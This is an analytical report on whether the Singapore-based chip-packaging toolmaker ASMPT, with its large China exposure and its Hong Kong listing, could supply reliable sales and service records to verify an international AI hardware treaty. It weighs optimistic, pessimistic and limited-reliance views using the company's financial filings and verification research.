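# ASMPT's China exposure and Hong Kong ties, and whether an AI treaty could rely on its reports

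## The company, its bonding machines and what a treaty would ask it to report

ASMPT Limited makes machines that package finished silicon chips into components, and machines that mount those components on circuit boards. It is headquartered in Singapore, registered in the Cayman Islands and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. It earned 42.2% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Report 2026* (2026). Its products include thermo-compression bonders, which join chips with heat and pressure. Makers of AI processors, and of the memory that sits beside them, are buying more of these bonders.

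ASMPT is of interest to anyone who wants to limit AI by treaty because a company that sells, installs and repairs bonding machines has a fair idea of where AI hardware comes from. Whether a treaty could rely on ASMPT to report this depends on law and politics, but also on what its records contain, which office keeps them and who owns the company.

### Checking a treaty through the toolmakers

A treaty on AI would probably limit hardware, because inspectors can count chips and factories more easily than training runs. It might cap the number of AI processors a country makes, or require each state to declare every plant that makes them. Either rule needs some check against cheating. One option is supplier-based verification, in which inspectors compare a state's declarations with what equipment makers know about their sales, installations and service. Inspectors can then look for a hidden factory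 by asking the firms whose machines it would need, rather than searching a whole country.

Suppose a state declares two packaging plants with forty bonders between them, but the makers' records show sixty bonders delivered to that country. Inspectors can then ask about the other twenty by serial number. Or suppose the totals match, but a service engineer replaced a heater in March at an undeclared address. Neither finding would prove a violation. The owner may have scrapped the twenty machines or sold them abroad, and the address may belong to a factory that packages phone chips. But inspectors would have specific machines and addresses to check instead of a whole country to search.

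The method suits goods that sell in small numbers, come from few makers and need the maker's help after the sale. Bonders do sell in small numbers. ASMPT's *Annual Report 2025* puts the world market for thermo-compression bonding at about US$760 million in 2025, rising to US$1.6 billion in 2028. If one machine costs US$1 million to US$2 million (a round assumption, only for scale), the 2025 market was about 380 to 760 machines. ASMPT's announced orders are also small. Its *Group Performance at a Glance* (2026), a statement on half-year results, presents a July 2026 order for "more than 50" bonders as notable news, and earlier announcements concerned batches of fifteen and nineteen. At these volumes, a treaty office could track each machine.

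ASMPT aims for 35 to 40% of the bonder market. Even if it reaches that target, rivals such as South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor will take most of the revenue, and ASMPT will have no records of their machines. A complete report from ASMPT would therefore miss more than half the market, so a treaty would need the same reports from the other makers.

### What a thermo-compression bonder does

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. To shorten the wait, manufacturers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked vertically and placed beside the processor. This is part of advanced packaging, which means joining several chips closely in one package so that they work almost as one. Manufacturers use bonders at more than one stage of this work. They build a memory stack roughly as follows.

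1. The memory maker etches fine holes through the chips while they are still part of a wafer, the silicon disc on which it makes hundreds of them together. It fills the holes with copper and adds rows of tiny bumps tipped with solder. The copper will carry signals up and down the finished stack.
2. It grinds the wafer until the silicon is thinner than a human hair, then saws it into separate chips.
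3. The bonder's head picks up one chip by suction. Cameras measure the position of that chip and of the one below, and the machine lines up the two sets of bumps to within about a thousandth of a millimetre.
4. The head presses the chip down and, within seconds, heats it past the melting point of the solder. The bumps fuse.
5. The head cools while it still holds the chip flat, so that the solder sets before the thin silicon can bend. Then it lets go.
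6. The machine repeats this for each layer. Resin fills the gaps, during bonding or afterwards, and the maker tests the stack.

A stack of twelve layers takes twelve such placements, so a processor with eight of these stacks needs 96 for its memory alone, if the bonder places every layer. One bad joint can spoil a stack, so buyers care a great deal about yield and work closely with the toolmaker to improve it. Oxide, the thin skin that forms on metal in air, is a persistent problem because it weakens the joint. A chemical called flux removes it but leaves residue in gaps that are very hard to wash. ASMPT sells a machine that uses flux and another that cleans the metal with plasma instead. Early in 2026, ASMPT reported that a customer had adopted its flux-based machine to make samples of sixteen-layer stacks. It said its flux-free process for these stacks was still in qualification, the long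 trial in which a customer decides whether to trust a tool in production.

In a common design, the finished stacks and the processor are then mounted on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, which sits on a larger base called the substrate. Chip-to-wafer bonding places chips on a wafer of interposers. Chip-to-substrate bonding, where ASMPT is strongest, attaches the assembled piece to the substrate. These assembled pieces keep getting larger. A large piece warps as it heats in an ordinary oven, whereas a bonder grips it throughout the heating.

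The buyer named on an order depends on which of these stages the machine is for. ASMPT says its chip-to-substrate machines go to packaging contractors (OSATs), which assemble and test chips for other firms. It says these contractors work for a customer it describes only as the leading one in advanced logic. Memory makers buy bonders for HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, a large chipmaker with its own factories placed a bulk order for chip-to-wafer machines.

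That last order shows a limit of this approach. ASMPT says the machines will package central processors for personal computers and for running AI models. A bonder in a building, declared or undeclared, is therefore evidence of advanced packaging but only suggestive evidence of AI chips. Someone has to look at the parts going into the machine to learn what it makes.

A plant might also do without thermo-compression bonders. Mass reflow, the older method, melts all the solder at once in an oven, and the industry has been moving from it to thermo-compression for demanding jobs. Hybrid bonding, a newer method, joins copper directly to copper without solder. ASMPT's second-generation hybrid bonder had reached the sampling stage with logic and memory customers by mid-2026. A treaty that named only thermo-compression bonders would become outdated, so its drafters would do better to define the machines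 by what they can join and how finely.

### The records at issue

The table lists the seven kinds of record that matter to an inspector, what each contains and who would normally hold it. The third column is based on how makers of expensive factory machines usually divide their work, and ASMPT may split its files differently.

| Record | What it contains | Who normally holds it | What it gives an inspector |
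|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Model, quantity, price, delivery date | The sales office that took it, with a copy in the group's order system | Warning of new capacity, months ahead |
| Buyer | Legal name, payment details, stated use | Sales, finance and export-control staff | A company to question |
| Serial number | The identity and build of one machine | The factory | A way to count each machine once |
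| Shipping address | Delivery site, carrier, customs papers | The logistics team at the shipping site | A place on the map |
| Installation report | Date, location, the customer's signed acceptance | The field-service team in the customer's region, with a copy to finance | Proof that the machine arrived and ran |
| Service visit | Engineer, date, fault, often running hours | The field-service team | Evidence that the machine is still there and busy |
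| Spare parts | Part, quantity, delivery address | The parts warehouse and the regional service office | A sign of continued use |

Orders are the earliest of these records but the weakest evidence. Customers sometimes cancel, so an inspector who added up orders would count some machines that were never delivered. ASMPT took HK$39 million in cancellation fees in the last quarter of 2025. Still, orders run well ahead of deliveries. ASMPT had US$793 million of unfilled orders at the end of 2025, and in the first half of 2026 its new orders were 1.43 times its billings. Over the same six months, advance payments from customers rose from HK$1.09 billion to HK$1.95 billion. These figures cover all its products, not just bonders, but they show that a treaty office reading orders and deposits could learn of a planned expansion before the machines were built.

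The buyer's name can also mislead. When a packaging contractor buys a machine to serve one chip designer, the contract names the contractor, not the designer. A front company could also buy a machine for the real user, and payment details can help trace that user by showing where the money came from. A list of sales would also miss machines that reach a customer before any sale. In the first half of 2026, ASMPT shipped a new machine, which bonds chips onto a rectangular panel, to its leading logic customer for qualification. It may not yet have booked that shipment as revenue. A treaty should ask for all shipments, including loans and evaluation machines.

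Serial numbers link the other reported details to a specific machine. Without them, an inspector cannot tell whether a bonder in one city is the same one that the factory shipped to another city two years earlier. A buyer can declare a machine, resell and move it, and report it as scrapped, without any discrepancy appearing in the toolmaker's sales file.

Of these records, the ones made after delivery are probably the best for finding a hidden plant. An installation report places a particular machine in a particular room on a particular day, and a later service visit shows that it is still there. Both depend on the customer continuing to call the maker. ASMPT generally covers its equipment for up to two years, and during that time an owner has a strong reason to report faults. The group drew HK$147 million from its warranty provision in 2025, and repairs on this scale leave many records.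 After the warranty ends, the records depend on the owner buying service and parts. An owner with something to hide could instead train its own technicians, buy parts through another company, or strip a second machine for spares, though it would lose output because these machines hold very fine tolerances.

A sensible reporting duty would cover the machine's whole life and treat a lack of expected reports as a reason to follow up. For example, if a bonder that used to need parts every few months stops needing them, someone should ask its owner why.

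### Where the firm keeps its people and its work

ASMPT describes its Hong Kong-listed parent, a Cayman entity, as an investment holding company whose subsidiaries design, build and sell the machines, so the parent will hold few customer files of its own. A treaty duty addressed to "ASMPT" would have to cover the subsidiaries, each of which is subject to the law of the place where it operates.

At the end of 2025 the group employed about 9,000 people, not counting about 1,600 temporary and outsourced workers. About 4,000 were in mainland China, 1,000 in Germany, 900 in Singapore, 700 in Hong Kong, 700 in Malaysia, 400 in Portugal, 300 in the United Kingdom and about 1,000 elsewhere. By mid-2026 the total had barely changed, but the number of temporary and outsourced workers had grown to about 2,000.

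The mainland has more than four times as many staff as Singapore, where the head office is, but its share of influence over decisions about bonders is smaller than its share of staff. Singapore leads research on advanced packaging for the whole group, so it very likely holds the designs and engineering files and handles much of the contact with the largest bonder customers. Munich leads research for the circuit-board business, which the company calls SMT (surface-mount technology). That business sells the machines that place components on boards, including the large boards inside AI servers. Hong Kong has 700 employees, the share listing, the share registrar and the auditor's office.

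It is less clear which factory builds the bonders. The best clue is in the tax notes of the half-year accounts, where ASMPT reports that its main Singapore subsidiary, ASMPT Singapore Pte. Ltd., pays no tax on profits from manufacturing "certain semiconductor products" from 2022 to 2031, under a government incentive for new industries. So ASMPT manufactures in Singapore as well as designing there. The note does not name the products, but bonders are a reasonable guess because the research team is also in Singapore. The group has been cutting back on the mainland, and in August 2025 it announced the liquidation of ASMPT Equipment (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd. as part of a reorganisation of its Chinese manufacturing. It may still make parts or whole machines for other product lines on the mainland, and perhaps modules for bonders.

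Service differs from manufacture in that the engineers who install and repair heavy equipment usually live near the customers, because a stopped production line costs its owner money by the hour. The installation report for a bonder in Taiwan or South Korea would start there, while one for a bonder in Suzhou would most likely start with ASMPT's mainland units, meaning its subsidiaries, staff and records in mainland China, excluding Hong Kong. Singapore may hold a copy of everything, which would put the treaty in a far better position because an office outside the mainland could answer an inspector's question from its own system. If service logs stay with the regional team, Chinese authorities will have the most control over the records most likely to expose a hidden Chinese plant. A treaty negotiator should ask ASMPT early whether Singapore holds copies, since this is a question about computer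 systems and should be easy for the company to answer.

### Who owns it and who runs it

The largest shareholder is ASM International, a Dutch maker of machines that lay thin films on wafers. On 30 June 2026 it held 103,003,000 shares, or 24.55%, through a wholly owned subsidiary. The other large holders in the half-year report are investment houses: Capital Group with 10.06%, FIL (the international arm of Fidelity) with 8.86%, JPMorgan Chase with 7.36%, most of it shares that it lends out as an agent, and BlackRock with 5.48%. Hong Kong's disclosure rules start at 5%, and no mainland Chinese investor appears above that line. Ownership alone therefore gives Beijing no lever. (The group does itself own 18.99% of a Shanghai-listed maker of packaging materials, which is a tie running the other way.)

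ASM International's chief executive, Hichem M'Saad, and chief financial officer, Paul Verhagen, both sit on ASMPT's board. The seats seem to come with their jobs, since M'Saad joined the board on the day he took charge of ASM International in May 2024, and Verhagen joined two weeks before he started as finance chief in 2021. Verhagen's seat is therefore likely to change hands in 2027. ASM (2026) announced in July that it will nominate Chris Figee, now finance chief of the Dutch telecoms company KPN, to succeed him as its finance chief, with a shareholder vote expected in March 2027.

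ASM International's quarter of the shares is by far the largest block, and it counts for more than a quarter of the votes at any meeting that many small holders skip. But it is not a majority, so ASM International cannot simply instruct ASMPT to open its service files, and the Dutch government could not get them opened by pressuring ASM International alone. The two executives can argue for opening the files in the boardroom, but they also owe duties to ASMPT itself.

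Robin Ng, chief executive since 2020, retired on 11 August 2026 and Bassel Haddad took over the same day, as ASMPT (2026) had announced in a stock-exchange filing of 21 July. Haddad came from SkyWater, an American contract chipmaker where he had earlier run the advanced-packaging business, and before that he spent fourteen years at Intel. The chief financial officer, Xu Yifan, joined the board on 19 October, according to *ASMPT：许一帆任公司执行董事* (2026) on the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网. The board has eight members: Haddad, Xu, four independent directors and two directors from ASM International. The person who would sign a reporting agreement therefore has direct experience of the American chip industry, though this does not determine how the company would react to a treaty.

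In 2024 several private-equity firms discussed buying ASMPT and taking it off the stock exchange. ASM International said that November that the talks had produced no deal, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. A buyout would probably have ended the published half-yearly accounts on which outsiders now depend.

Since then the group has given up two businesses. On 3 June 2026 it sold NEXX, its American unit, which made equipment for depositing metal on wafers, for HK$851 million. ASMPT had said it planned the sale so that it could concentrate on packaging. On 26 June it gave up its interest in SWAT, a mainland subsidiary it owned jointly with others, by cancelling its shares. It received no cash and booked a loss of HK$153 million.

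Neither unit made bonders, but the sales point to a gap that a treaty would have to close. When a company sells a subsidiary, the subsidiary's customer files normally go with it, so a seller that had promised to report on its machines may lose the right to see the records. A reporting duty would have to bind the buyer as well, or require the seller to keep copies. Either rule would have to be in place before the sale, because the treaty could not compel a new owner outside it to report.

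ASMPT's circuit-board business nearly became a much larger test of this. In January 2026 the company began reviewing the unit's future, considering a sale, a joint venture or a separate listing. Later that year, three unnamed people told Reuters that IDG Capital, a China-focused investment firm, was the most advanced bidder, and that a deal could value the unit at more than US$1 billion. The Standard adds that ASMPT wanted US$1.5 billion and that two other private-equity firms, FountainVest and Triton, had also held talks. ASMPT had not commented when the report appeared, so the account rests on the three sources. On 5 November the board decided to keep the business. According to Zhong (2026), also in The Standard, the company's reasoning was that demand from AI data centres had improved the unit's prospects. ASMPT now expects the unit's revenue to reach about US$1.6 billion in 2027, double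 the 2025 level. AI-related work made up more than half of the unit's orders in 2026 up to that point.

The decision keeps two sets of records that could help verify a treaty within one company. ASMPT can see where its bonders go and where manufacturers install its machines for assembling AI server boards. An unexplained cluster of both in one region would be a stronger clue than a cluster of either alone. The board machines are much weaker evidence than the bonders because they also build electronics for cars and phones.

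## Three views on whether a treaty could rely on ASMPT

ASMPT's records could help expose a hidden packaging plant, but only if the company can and will hand over all of them. An optimist would say that ASMPT runs much of its bonder business from Singapore, outside China's jurisdiction. A pessimist would argue that the company has too many staff and too much revenue in China for anyone to trust what it reports about China. Others would treat the reports as one source among several, or accept them only if China consented. No published proposal for verifying an AI agreement seems to discuss ASMPT, so the three views below apply more general arguments to the company.

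### What verification researchers say about suppliers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early version of the idea. In its scheme, AI chips log traces of what they compute, inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips, and a consortium of governments keeps a directory of who owns each chip. The sample proves little if chips are missing from the directory, so governments need to know about every fab (a factory that makes chips on wafers). Shavit suggests that countries could detect each other's new fabs by monitoring the supply chain for lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits on silicon. Packaging plants are less concentrated than fabs, so Shavit would instead track wafers and cut chips from one holder to the next, and hold the most recent holder responsible for any that disappeared. This works for chips that start at a known fab.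 A state with a secret fab would still need to package its chips somewhere, and bonder records could help detect that.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes the most direct case for monitoring suppliers. A state might install undeclared machines at a declared fab, so Baker would have inspectors look for the machines and monitor what the fab buys. A state might also build a fab that it never declares. Inspectors can't audit the purchases of a fab they don't know about, so for this case Baker proposes to "monitor the sales of fab suppliers". The same reasoning applies to packaging plants and the firms that sell them bonders.

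*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation each one needs. Governments can study customs records and financial transactions without asking the suspected state, but they need its permission to inspect a fab. Tracking features built into chips need the agreement of hardware manufacturers. Reports from toolmakers are not among the ten, and ASMPT's would fit more than one category. A report from its Singapore office that it shipped a bonder to Suzhou would resemble customs data, because China has no say in it. Information from the engineer who repaired the bonder in Suzhou would be closer to an inspection, because China can refuse. Much of the disagreement about ASMPT is over which of these two kinds most of its useful records are.

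Other proposals treat toolmakers mainly as firms whose sales governments should restrict. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above a fixed amount of computing and controls exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them. To find existing chips, the coalition would use supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists restrictions on critical chipmaking equipment and surveillance for new fabs. Export restrictions would provide some of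 the same information as a reporting duty, since a firm that needs a licence has to tell its government who the buyer is. They would provide much less information about what happens to the machine after delivery.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including those from MIRI and from Wasil and colleagues. Six of the eight track chip production. Only two control exports of fab equipment, and the comparison has no category for reports by toolmakers. One of the eight is Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*. Koopmanschap and Barten credit it with fab inspections, production tracking and a registry of chip locations, but not with controls on fab equipment. IAPS's summary of *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that it makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. (IAPS,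 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank with two contributors to the work.)

Koopmanschap and Barten favour tracking chipmaking equipment, though they expect it to matter more later. They think a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. If dangerous AI comes to need less computing, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough, and tracking the equipment would then help to catch it. Legal and commercial obstacles and disputes over sovereignty are most of the problem with ASMPT, but Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They warn that these other obstacles may get in the way before technical limits do.

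Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the main case for doubt in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance alone: security features built into AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They place information from suppliers among fifteen other mechanisms that they call "merely supplemental", because each is too narrow or too easy to evade. They are referring to firms that supply data centres, but the criticism also applies to makers of chip tools. They also plan for a government organising chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive the inspectors together. Of all the points in these works, this comes closest to the worry that a firm like ASMPT, with ties to the inspected state,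 may be unable to report honestly even if it wants to.

### The case for relying on ASMPT

At its strongest, the optimist's argument goes like this:

1. A plant that packages AI chips in quantity needs many precise bonding machines, and few companies make them.
2. ASMPT, one of those companies, has its headquarters and its advanced-packaging research in Singapore, and probably builds its bonders there.
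3. Its chip-to-substrate bonders go to packaging contractors that serve the leading maker of advanced logic chips. That customer is presumably TSMC of Taiwan, so many of the records should begin outside mainland China.
4. ASMPT prepares its accounts from the same orders, shipments and customer acceptances that a treaty would ask for. Auditors check the accounts, so it would be risky to invent or leave out a sale.
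5. Singapore can order a company on its territory to report these facts, and can check the answers, without Beijing's permission.

If all five hold, a treaty office could receive a reliable list of ASMPT's bonders from a state that has no obvious reason to protect a hidden Chinese plant.

The contractor orders show that ASMPT has good records of machines in places where few people expect a secret factory, but they are weak evidence about its records in China. An optimist can reasonably reply that inspectors can use subtraction to limit how many machines could be in China, without any files from the mainland units. Suppose ASMPT's factory has built 500 bonders (an invented figure), and inspectors have confirmed that 410 are still at known sites outside China. Then no more than 90 can be in China. If China has declared 65 of ASMPT's bonders, its government has up to 25 more to explain.

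Subtraction can show how many machines are missing but not where they are. It also needs repeated checks, because a contractor elsewhere could resell an old bonder to a buyer in China. And it fails if ASMPT builds some of its bonders on the mainland, since those machines might never appear on Singapore's list. The view therefore depends most on Singapore having complete build and shipping records for every bonder, including those bound for China. ASMPT has not published enough to show whether Singapore has them.

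Financial audits protect against a toolmaker that lies about its sales, but they offer little protection against a customer that lies to the toolmaker. An auditor checks whether a sale took place and whether the customer will pay. If a front company buys a bonder, pays for it and sends it on to a secret plant, ASMPT's accounts will still be correct. Baker and colleagues also count financial audits among their supplementary methods. They note that people can forge the documents, although this is harder when employees have a safe way to report it.

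The case for relying on ASMPT also depends on how widely the industry spreads its packaging work. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for frontier AI processors, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. This concentration helps a treaty but weakens the case for asking toolmakers, because inspectors could watch a few known plants instead. Bonder records become more valuable as work moves to contractors with many sites. ASMPT's sales to such contractors suggest that this shift has begun, at least for one stage of the process.

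### The case against

The pessimist begins with the country that other governments would most want to check:

1. The United States and China lead AI development, so each will want strong evidence about the other. For ASMPT this makes China the hard case.
2. The records most likely to expose a hidden Chinese plant come from installing and repairing machines there, and mainland engineers probably do that work.
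3. Beijing can forbid those employees to send such records abroad. It can also punish the whole company, which depends on China for much of its revenue.
4. Under that pressure, ASMPT would leave out what Beijing wanted left out.
5. Other governments could not tell an edited report from a complete one.

If so, the reports would be least reliable where the treaty needs them most. They could even do harm, because other governments might relax after seeing a clean report.

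The premise about pressure from Beijing is plausible but not certain. Chinese factories need ASMPT's machines and repairs, so punishing the company would hurt them too. ASMPT's directors would also have to consider what Singapore or the United States might do to a firm that filed false reports. But the pessimist's argument holds even if ASMPT would sometimes resist, because other governments will discount a report that finds nothing wrong if they suspect ASMPT might give in.

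The argument depends most on its last premise, that nobody outside could notice the editing. If Beijing instead banned the reports openly, other governments would know that something had changed, even if service reports stopped arriving from only one Chinese city. Baker and colleagues observe that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach. An open ban might therefore damage the treaty less than secret editing, because edited reports would still arrive on schedule, with a few addresses missing.

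However, a refusal tells inspectors something only if China has already promised to allow the reports. Without that promise, China might forbid them for every factory in the country on grounds of sovereignty or data security. Because the ban would also cover plants that comply with the treaty, a missing report would give inspectors no reason to suspect any particular factory.

Baker and colleagues mention staff at supplier companies as possible whistleblowers, and an engineer who has repaired bonders inside an undeclared plant would know a great deal. But Baker and colleagues add that important parts of a whistleblower programme, such as regular interviews, need the inspected state's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might physically or digitally stop employees from reaching inspectors. ASMPT's mainland engineers have the most to tell, but they are also the easiest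 for Beijing to silence, so a treaty should not count on them to replace the company's reports.

Even if every premise is right, the conclusion applies only to machines in China, and a treaty also has to watch other countries. The MIRI draft aims for worldwide membership because, if only the two leading powers stopped, some other country would eventually catch up. An undeclared plant in a third country would usually get its bonders and repairs from ASMPT offices outside the mainland, and Beijing would often have no reason to interfere. A pessimist could therefore reject ASMPT's reports about China and still want its reports about other countries.

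### The case for a limited role

A treaty could rely less on ASMPT's reports by combining them with other evidence. Wasil and colleagues make the general argument that "no single method is foolproof", but that methods that fail for different reasons can cover for each other. Customs records, for example, miss a machine that never crosses a border. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones can pass for ordinary buildings because they have the same cooling equipment as hospitals and offices. A record of bonder sales does not depend on how a building looks, but it cannot reveal AI chips that someone has already packaged and hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.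 Many of the rest probably have ordinary owners too, but bonder records would not help to find those that don't.

This position depends most on the assumption that the sources fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that three checks would each miss a hidden plant half the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). If a single order from Beijing can spoil all three, they all miss it half the time, and the second and third checks add nothing. A treaty office that compared ASMPT's mainland service logs with Chinese customs data would be close to the second case, since Chinese authorities have power over both. Singapore's export declarations would be a better check on the service logs. They would be a poor check on ASMPT's own shipping list, though, because the company supplies the information for both.

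Several offices within ASMPT could also vouch for the same report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that organisations doing high-risk work should periodically submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each asserting that no forbidden research is under way or planned. It does not apply the idea to toolmakers, but ASMPT could adapt it by having factory staff, export-control staff and regional service managers each sign for the part of the report they know about. This would help most if the signatories lived under different governments, because no single government could pressure them all.

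Baker and colleagues give a further reason to keep a weak source, which is that a state avoiding one check may expose itself to another. In their example, a state hides a data centre underwater to escape satellites, but has to hire one of the few companies that can build one there, and someone at the company reveals the project. Similarly, a state that kept ASMPT's engineers out of a secret plant would need technicians and parts from elsewhere, so more people would know about it.

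The other way to limit the role of the reports is to accept them only if China consents. Shavit's scheme requires the inspected state's continuing consent, and the MIRI draft makes China one of the coalition's two leaders. Consent would remove the legal obstacle for ASMPT's mainland units and let inspectors visit the addresses the company reported. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such visits can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist.

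This second position assumes that a government that agrees to the reports won't alter them. Shavit gives some reason to think so, because each government gains from knowing that its rivals are keeping the rules and would lose that knowledge if the system collapsed. But Shavit also assumes that the inspected party will break the rules if it can still appear to comply. Such a government might sign the treaty, permit the reports and remove a few lines. So although consent would get other governments more records, they would still want to compare ASMPT's reports with evidence from elsewhere to decide how far to believe them.

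How much evidence a treaty needs also depends on what it will do with a suspicious report. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors can respond to an ambiguous finding by asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding a temporary halt to computing, or imposing partial penalties. A mismatch in ASMPT's figures would easily justify a question and probably an investigation of one site, but it would be weak grounds for a penalty. On the published arguments, using the reports only to prompt questions and investigations is the easiest approach to defend, because it would still work if some of ASMPT's records were missing, though not if ASMPT could report nothing about China.

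### Where the three views part

The optimist and the pessimist disagree partly about what outsiders can see. If public accounts and customs data already give a fair picture of ASMPT's sales in China, Beijing would take a risk by altering the private reports, because they might no longer match those sources. If outsiders can see only one revenue figure for bonders and every other product combined, someone could remove twenty machines from a report undetected.

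They also differ over what the mainland units may disclose, which could depend on the kind of record. Chinese officials might allow a list of serial numbers to leave the country but object to releasing the address of a sensitive plant, or running hours that could be used to estimate its output. Timing could matter as much as content. If Beijing later banned such transfers, it could not recall service reports already copied to Singapore, but it could decide each time whether to release reports kept on a server in China.

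The parent company is listed in Hong Kong, where most PRC law does not apply. An optimist sees the city as a second place outside the mainland from which regulators could demand accurate information. A pessimist notes that Beijing can extend national laws to Hong Kong by adding them to Annex III of the Basic Law, which lists the national laws that apply there, and might use the city to put pressure on the parent.

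The three views differ most over whether China is a party to the treaty. Shavit's scheme and the MIRI draft both assume that the inspected state has agreed to inspection. That case is easier for ASMPT because its mainland units could report lawfully, and other governments would mainly have to worry about the reports being edited. If China stays out, the pessimist's premises about bans and punishment apply in full, and a treaty would have to rely on whatever ASMPT could release from Singapore and its other offices outside the mainland.

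## What ASMPT sells in China and how much of it outsiders can see

ASMPT publishes its revenue by country and by type of product, but not how much of each product it sells in each country. Outsiders can therefore see that China buys a lot of ASMPT's equipment, but not whether it buys thermo-compression bonders. If someone left a few bonders out of a private report to a treaty office, the public accounts would be unlikely to reveal the omission.

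### How much of the revenue comes from China

In the first half of 2026, ASMPT earned HK$3,758.5 million of its HK$8,902.6 million revenue from customers in China. The table compares this with earlier periods and excludes NEXX, which the group has since sold. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures. The advanced-packaging figures are approximate, because ASMPT gives them in US dollars and some have to be calculated from growth rates.

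| Period | Total revenue (HK$ million) | Revenue from China (HK$ million) | China's share | Advanced packaging, all countries (HK$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12,483.2 | 5,065.1 | 40.6% | about 3,190 |
| 2025 | 13,736.2 | 5,670.4 | 41.3% | about 4,150 |
| First half of 2025 | 6,249.3 | 2,383.3 | 38.1% | about 2,260 |
| Second half of 2025 | 7,486.9 | 3,287.1 | 43.9% | about 1,890 |
| First half of 2026 | 8,902.6 | 3,758.5 | 42.2% | about 2,650 |

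China has accounted for roughly two-fifths of ASMPT's revenue since the start of 2024, with no clear trend. ASMPT describes a rise in China's share from 38.1% in the first half of 2025 to 42.2% in the first half of 2026, but the share was 43.9% in the half-year between them. Between the two first halves, sales in China grew by 58% and sales elsewhere by 33%, so China accounted for about 52% of the group's sales growth.

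"China" in ASMPT's revenue table probably covers both the mainland and Hong Kong. The table has no line for Hong Kong and no note explaining where Hong Kong customers are counted, but ASMPT lists Hong Kong and "mainland China" separately when it counts employees. The table of long-term assets also supports this reading. If "China" excluded Hong Kong there, Hong Kong's assets would fall under unlisted places, which together hold only HK$27.2 million. That seems too little for the offices and equipment of 700 Hong Kong staff.

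If Hong Kong is not part of "China", its sales must be in the line for other places, which came to HK$40.3 million in the first half of 2026, or less than 0.5% of revenue. If it is part of "China", the mainland's share is somewhat below 42.2%, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The table poses a bigger problem for a treaty because it sorts revenue by the customer's location, which may not be where the machine ends up. A Hong Kong purchasing company could send a bonder on to Shenzhen or Vietnam.

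### What ASMPT depends on China for

ASMPT would find it very hard to do without its Chinese sales. Its adjusted gross margin in the first half of 2026 was 41.2%. If sales in China earned the same margin, they brought in about HK$1,550 million of gross profit. That is more than the group's adjusted operating profit of HK$1,242.6 million, so without China ASMPT would have made an operating loss until it cut its costs.

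No single Chinese buyer has this much power over the company, because no customer anywhere accounted for more than 10% of revenue in 2025. The five largest together accounted for about 19% in the first half of 2026. The danger to ASMPT would come from a government that could turn many customers away at once.

Most of this business seems to have little to do with AI processors. ASMPT attributes the rise in China's share mainly to wire bonders, which connect a chip to its package with very fine wires, and die bonders, which fix a chip to its base. It links demand for these machines to AI infrastructure, but a data centre needs many chips besides processors, including those that manage its power. Electric-car makers also buy ASMPT's circuit-board machines. So Beijing could threaten a large part of ASMPT's income even if the company had never sold a thermo-compression bonder in China.

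At the end of 2025, ASMPT also had HK$1,749 million of long-term assets in China. This was 36% of the long-term assets it breaks down by location, and slightly more than it had in the whole of Europe. The figure excludes its stake in Shenzhen Original Advanced Compounds, a Shanghai-listed company that makes packaging materials and equipment. ASMPT received the shares, along with cash, in November 2025, when it sold the company its 49% share of a joint venture, Advanced Assembly Materials International. Without the HK$1.11 billion gain from that sale, ASMPT's continuing business would have made a small loss that year.

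ASMPT's stake in the company was 18.99% at the end of 2025, down from about 21% before the company issued other new shares. The 29 million shares were worth HK$2,365 million at market prices, nearly twice ASMPT's adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026. Beijing could also put pressure on ASMPT by threatening this stake, because Chinese regulators oversee both the company and the exchange where it is listed, and ASMPT could not easily sell so many shares quickly.

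It gives a treaty office almost nothing in return. The Shenzhen company's main products include lead frames, the stamped metal pieces that hold simpler chips, whereas AI processors sit on substrates. ASMPT does not control the company and could not order it to open its customer files. The two firms also trade few parts. In the first half of 2026, ASMPT sold the Shenzhen company's affiliates HK$179,000 of spare parts and bought HK$417,000 from them.

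### What the accounts allow

Readers can use the accounts to estimate how much advanced-packaging equipment China could have bought, but only within very wide limits. The calculation for the first half of 2026 follows.

1. ASMPT earned US$339.0 million from advanced packaging worldwide, or about HK$2,650 million.
2. It earned HK$3,758.5 million from China. This is more than HK$2,650 million, so every advanced-packaging sale could have been to China.
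3. It earned HK$5,144.1 million from everywhere else. This is also more than HK$2,650 million, so every advanced-packaging sale could have been outside China.

Based on the revenue tables alone, China's share could therefore be anything from none to all of it, though neither extreme is likely.

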